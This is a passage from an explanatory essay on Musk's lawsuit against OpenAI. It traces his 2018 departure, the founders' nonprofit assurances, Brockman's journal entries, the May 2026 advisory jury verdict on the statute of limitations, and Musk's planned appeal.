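Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff on February 20, 2018. He publicly cited a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. At trial, Brockman said Musk had rejected every proposal to limit his authority and then left, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026). Musk said he left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders.

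The public reason for Musk's departure was true but incomplete. By OpenAI's own account, he told the staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, and he could hardly help run OpenAI while building a competitor. He never built one at Tesla, and instead started xAI in 2023.

There is good evidence that Musk wanted control and did not get it, but that dispute peaked five months before he left. In those months he considered the coin offering and proposed the merger with Tesla. He was also not the only one who wanted to part ways. OpenAI admits that the others privately discussed removing him from the board in November 2017, and Brockman wrote in his journal that "we want him out". They decided against it, partly because Sutskever felt it would be wrong.

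Lost trust explains the events of September 2017 better than it explains Musk's departure in February 2018. In his January email Musk complained about management, money and Google, and told the others that he had "a lot of respect" for their abilities. He most likely left because he had concluded that only Tesla could pay for OpenAI's work, and his partners would not join Tesla. His insistence on control had already ruled out the obvious alternative, a for-profit company that he helped to fund but did not run.

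Zilis called the result a "weird halfway breakup". She asked Musk whether she should stay close to the founders "to keep information flowing" or pull away, and he told her to stay close. According to OPB, Altman said some employees' morale improved because they had disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach. Others worried about funding and wondered whether Musk would "take a vengeance on us".

Musk still gave advice. On December 17, 2018, Altman told him that OpenAI was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft, and offered to talk about fundraising. "Sounds good," Musk replied. Nine days later he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%." He compared it to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX. Even several hundred million dollars would not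 be enough, he wrote: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

OpenAI cites this email as evidence that Musk told it to raise billions, but "forget it" could just as easily be advice to give up. Musk did not say where the money should come from. Less than three months later, OpenAI announced its for-profit arm.

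## What had the founders promised about the nonprofit, and what did the court decide?

Musk argued that this for-profit arm and the later Microsoft deals broke the terms on which he had given OpenAI money. OpenAI replied that his money came with no such terms.

Musk says he paid for a charity that would be a "counterpoint" to Google's DeepMind, which sought profits and kept its code private. In 2015 Altman texted him asking for $30 million over five years. Before paying, Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman replied that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

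Musk said he could accept a small for-profit arm that supported the charity, provided it did not come to dominate. In his view, that happened once OpenAI's staff and intellectual property had moved into the arm and Microsoft had invested $13 billion. The charity now owns about a quarter of the company. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that his lawyer, Molo, compared the arm to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

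OpenAI says its mission was always for AGI to benefit everyone, that the nonprofit was a way to get there, and that nobody promised to keep one legal structure forever. Musk himself suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit in 2015, and in 2017 he backed a for-profit that he would run. OpenAI also argues that his gifts were too general to create a trust, and notes that it had spent them years before he sued. The nonprofit still controls the business, and by the trial its stake was worth roughly $200 billion, so OpenAI's lawyers disputed that the charity had been looted.

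### The founding documents

OpenAI filed its legal charter, a certificate of incorporation, in Delaware in December 2015. In it, the founders said OpenAI's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. They wrote that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

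In the launch announcement that month, Brockman and Sutskever called OpenAI a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

Anyone who read these documents in 2015 would have expected a charity to do the research, which supports Musk's case. But neither document rules out a for-profit subsidiary, which American charities can own, and neither mentions his donations. To sue as a donor, Musk had to show that he had attached terms to his own gifts.

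Musk testified that no written agreement governed his donations. He could still claim a charitable trust, since a donor can set terms through letters and conversations, but the court had to work out those terms from the messages of people who kept changing their minds. In March 2025, when Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's conversion, she called it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed at all, Law360 reported. Ten months later, after extensive discovery, she said a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk not to convert, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

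Musk's clearest evidence of an assurance dates from September 2017, just after the for-profit talks collapsed. Altman wrote to him on September 21, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In an email that the judge cited and Bloomberg Law quoted, Zilis told him that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure." But Altman and Brockman were describing what they wanted at the time, which is weaker than a promise. Musk had also made most of his cash donations by then. Most of what he gave afterwards was rent, so he cannot have given much money because of these messages.

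### Openness, nonprofit status and public benefit

Musk claimed two conditions, open source and nonprofit status, which are separate but easily confused. OpenAI's preferred test, whether AGI benefits everyone, is a third criterion. A charity can keep its research secret, and a company can give its work away, as Meta did with its Llama models. Either could build AI that helps the public or harms it.

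Musk's case on openness is weak because he replied "Yup" when Sutskever suggested that OpenAI would eventually share less of its research. Sutskever wrote to the other founders on January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He worried that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use published research to build an unsafe system. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science".

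Musk's one-word reply is weak evidence of a considered opinion, but he was co-chairman, the message was short and he did not object. Given that and the words "when applicable" in the certificate, he could hardly have believed that OpenAI had promised to publish everything.

The email is also a little embarrassing for OpenAI. The founders had just publicly presented openness as a principle, but Sutskever privately treated it partly as a way to hire people, writing that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". He didn't mention profits or shareholders, so Musk's "Yup" doesn't show whether Musk would accept them.

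OpenAI later removed the open-source language from its certificate, apparently in 2022, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why Musk had not made xAI an open-source nonprofit if he believed AGI required one. That is a fair question about his sincerity, but Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his choices then are poor evidence of what Altman told him in 2015.

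Musk has a better case on nonprofit status, at least up to the summer of 2017, but his own later statements weaken it. OpenAI published notes of a September 2017 call in which Sutskever proposed a new company "beholden to the mission", and Musk agreed that this sounded better than an ordinary corporation alongside the nonprofit. Musk said he "would not shut down the non-profit, should still exist in some form". Sutskever did not mind either way, as long as "the main entity" was in some sense philanthropic.

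The for-profit was going to be the main organization from the start, and the charity would survive "in some form". This is very hard to reconcile with a small for-profit arm that must never dominate. OpenAI also overstates its case when it says Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", because nobody in the published notes proposed that the nonprofit would control the company. Musk also said it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the "moral high ground".

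Musk could reply that a charitable trust exists for the public's benefit, so a donor who later offers to break its terms does not release the charity from them. If OpenAI held his money in trust, his enthusiasm for a for-profit in 2017 did not permit it to create one in 2019. But this reply works only if the trust existed, and his behavior in 2017 is some of the best evidence that he had never thought of his gifts as held in trust.

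The court hardly touched on public benefit. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped the lawyers from arguing about AI safety. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". With the jury out of the room, she called the proceeding "a gigantic irony", because Musk was warning about a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit competitor. OpenAI's lawyers pointed instead to the nonprofit's wealth. Its $200 billion could pay for a great deal of good, but a charity's assets are a poor measure of whether AGI will benefit everyone.

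### Brockman's journal

The journal matters most as evidence of whether Musk's partners misled him in the fall of 2017. Musk's lawyers relied heavily on notes dated November 6. By then the for-profit talks had failed, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, and the two men were trying to avoid ending up at Tesla.

Musk's lawyers presented one line from Brockman's notes, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", as an admission of a secret plan. Brockman wrote it after a breakfast with Sutskever, and added that they also wanted to get back to work and that it was "not super clear how we get there". Earlier in the notes, Sutskever had said his preferences were "not set in stone" and that he could be happy in a nonprofit. Brockman eventually ranked their options: a b-corp with suitable controls, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something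 else. They did prefer a b-corp, but they had no plan for getting one. The preference was not much of a secret either, since OpenAI says they had asked Zilis whether a b-corp with Musk was still possible, and she had told them it might be in six to nine months.

In the most quoted line, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He was working out what to tell Musk and trying not to make a promise he might break. He went straight on to draft the message: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". OpenAI reads the passage this way and is clearly right, though the line sounds like a confession when quoted on its own.

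The context helps OpenAI less with another line. Brockman could not see them creating a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and he predicted that Musk would "correctly" say his partners had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit, "just without him". Musk's lawyers left off the last three words, which help OpenAI a little because Musk already knew that his partners liked the idea of a for-profit. But he may not have known that they were thinking of going ahead after pushing him out. That is still a lack of candor, and Brockman himself used the word "correctly". OpenAI insists in its commentary that "no one ever lied to Elon", which may be true but doesn't address whether they were candid with him.

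Molo also pressed Brockman at trial on the phrase "morally bankrupt", which Brockman had used after describing a meeting with Musk that went unexpectedly well. Musk thought donors would "run to the hills" when they heard the founders needed $10 billion, but he encouraged the founders to try and offered to shrink his own title if it would help. Brockman ruled out converting to a b-corp without Musk, concluding that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Sixteen months later OpenAI did create a for-profit without Musk, but by then he had left by choice, and Altman later reminded him that he had turned down shares in it.

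"From him" is an odd phrase, because a charity does not belong to its biggest donor. Brockman was worried about cutting out a partner, and he would apparently have happily converted OpenAI to a for-profit with Musk on board. So the line is better evidence that he felt guilty toward Musk than that he believed OpenAI had to stay a nonprofit.

Overall, the full entries favor OpenAI on whether its leaders made a false promise, and Musk on whether they were open with him. They do not settle the leaders' motives. OpenAI's extract contains a marked cut, and the company left out Brockman's wish for $1 billion, a wish that fits poorly with its story of people thinking only about the mission.

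### The verdict of May 18, 2026

The jurors did not have to choose between these readings, because the eight-question form Gonzalez Rogers gave them started with the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. Musk's claims were in time only if he had learned of the alleged breach after August 2021, three years before he filed the federal case. For his claim against Microsoft, which he sued later, the cutoff was November 2021, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI, Altman trial* (2026).

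OpenAI argued that Musk had sued years too late. His direct donations had stopped in 2017, the for-profit arm dated from 2019, and Eddy told the jury that any trust had ended with Musk's last contribution in September 2020. Musk answered that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's $10 billion investment around the start of 2023, or at least that he did not know of it until then.

That answer fits his claim that he could tolerate a small for-profit arm, since on this view OpenAI did nothing seriously wrong until the arm grew. But it undercuts his claim that he gave on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit. If that was the condition, OpenAI broke it in March 2019, and Musk knew at once. He emailed Altman that month asking him to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". In September 2020, after Microsoft got an exclusive license to the language model GPT-3,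 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". That is close to the complaint he later took to court, and he made it almost a year before the cut-off. His texts to Altman in October 2022, calling OpenAI's $20 billion valuation a "bait and switch", fit his timeline better, but the earlier remarks still suggest he knew sooner.

While the jurors deliberated, Gonzalez Rogers started hearing evidence on remedies. Musk's damages expert, Wazzan, had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce a verdict. All nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late on both the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims. Law360 says the jurors never needed to consider Microsoft's role, while Daily Journal says they found the claim against Microsoft late as well. The judge dismissed that claim in any case.

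The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge had said beforehand that she would probably follow it on timing, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. She had declined to decide the timing question before trial because it depended on disputed facts. She adopted the verdict immediately and said that substantial evidence supported it, according to Michigan Public (2026). "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said.

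Both sides then exaggerated the verdict. Savitt, for OpenAI, said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when. The jurors made neither finding. They answered only the timing questions, as the form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) shows. But Musk was wrong to call the result a mere technicality, because the jurors had to reject his account of when he learned what OpenAI was doing, and that account was central to his claim that its leaders had deceived him.

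No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether Altman promised him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, or whether the for-profit arm broke any such promise. Musk dropped his fraud claims, which removed the question of whether Brockman deliberately misled him. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 after negotiating conditions, but they did not rule on what the founders had told Musk ten years earlier.

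### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so Musk would be challenging the judge's decision rather than the jury's. That may not help him much, because appeals courts seldom overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. Fortune reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested the date on which his time to sue ran out was a factual matter. He would probably do better to argue that she had misstated the law, for example on when the time limit starts for a breach that happens in stages.

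Musk had only announced that he would appeal when some headlines in May described the appeal as already under way. As of early December 2026, no Ninth Circuit ruling had been reported, possibly because the rest of the case was still open in Oakland. A party can normally appeal only after the trial court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.

OpenAI's counterclaims were among the issues still unresolved. In August, Musk responded to their 127 allegations and denied that he had been "incensed" when he left the board in 2018, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). He also accused OpenAI of "unclean hands", a defense against parties who ask a court for fairness after acting unfairly themselves. OpenAI had raised the same defense at trial over his attempts to hire its staff, but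 the jurors never reached it.
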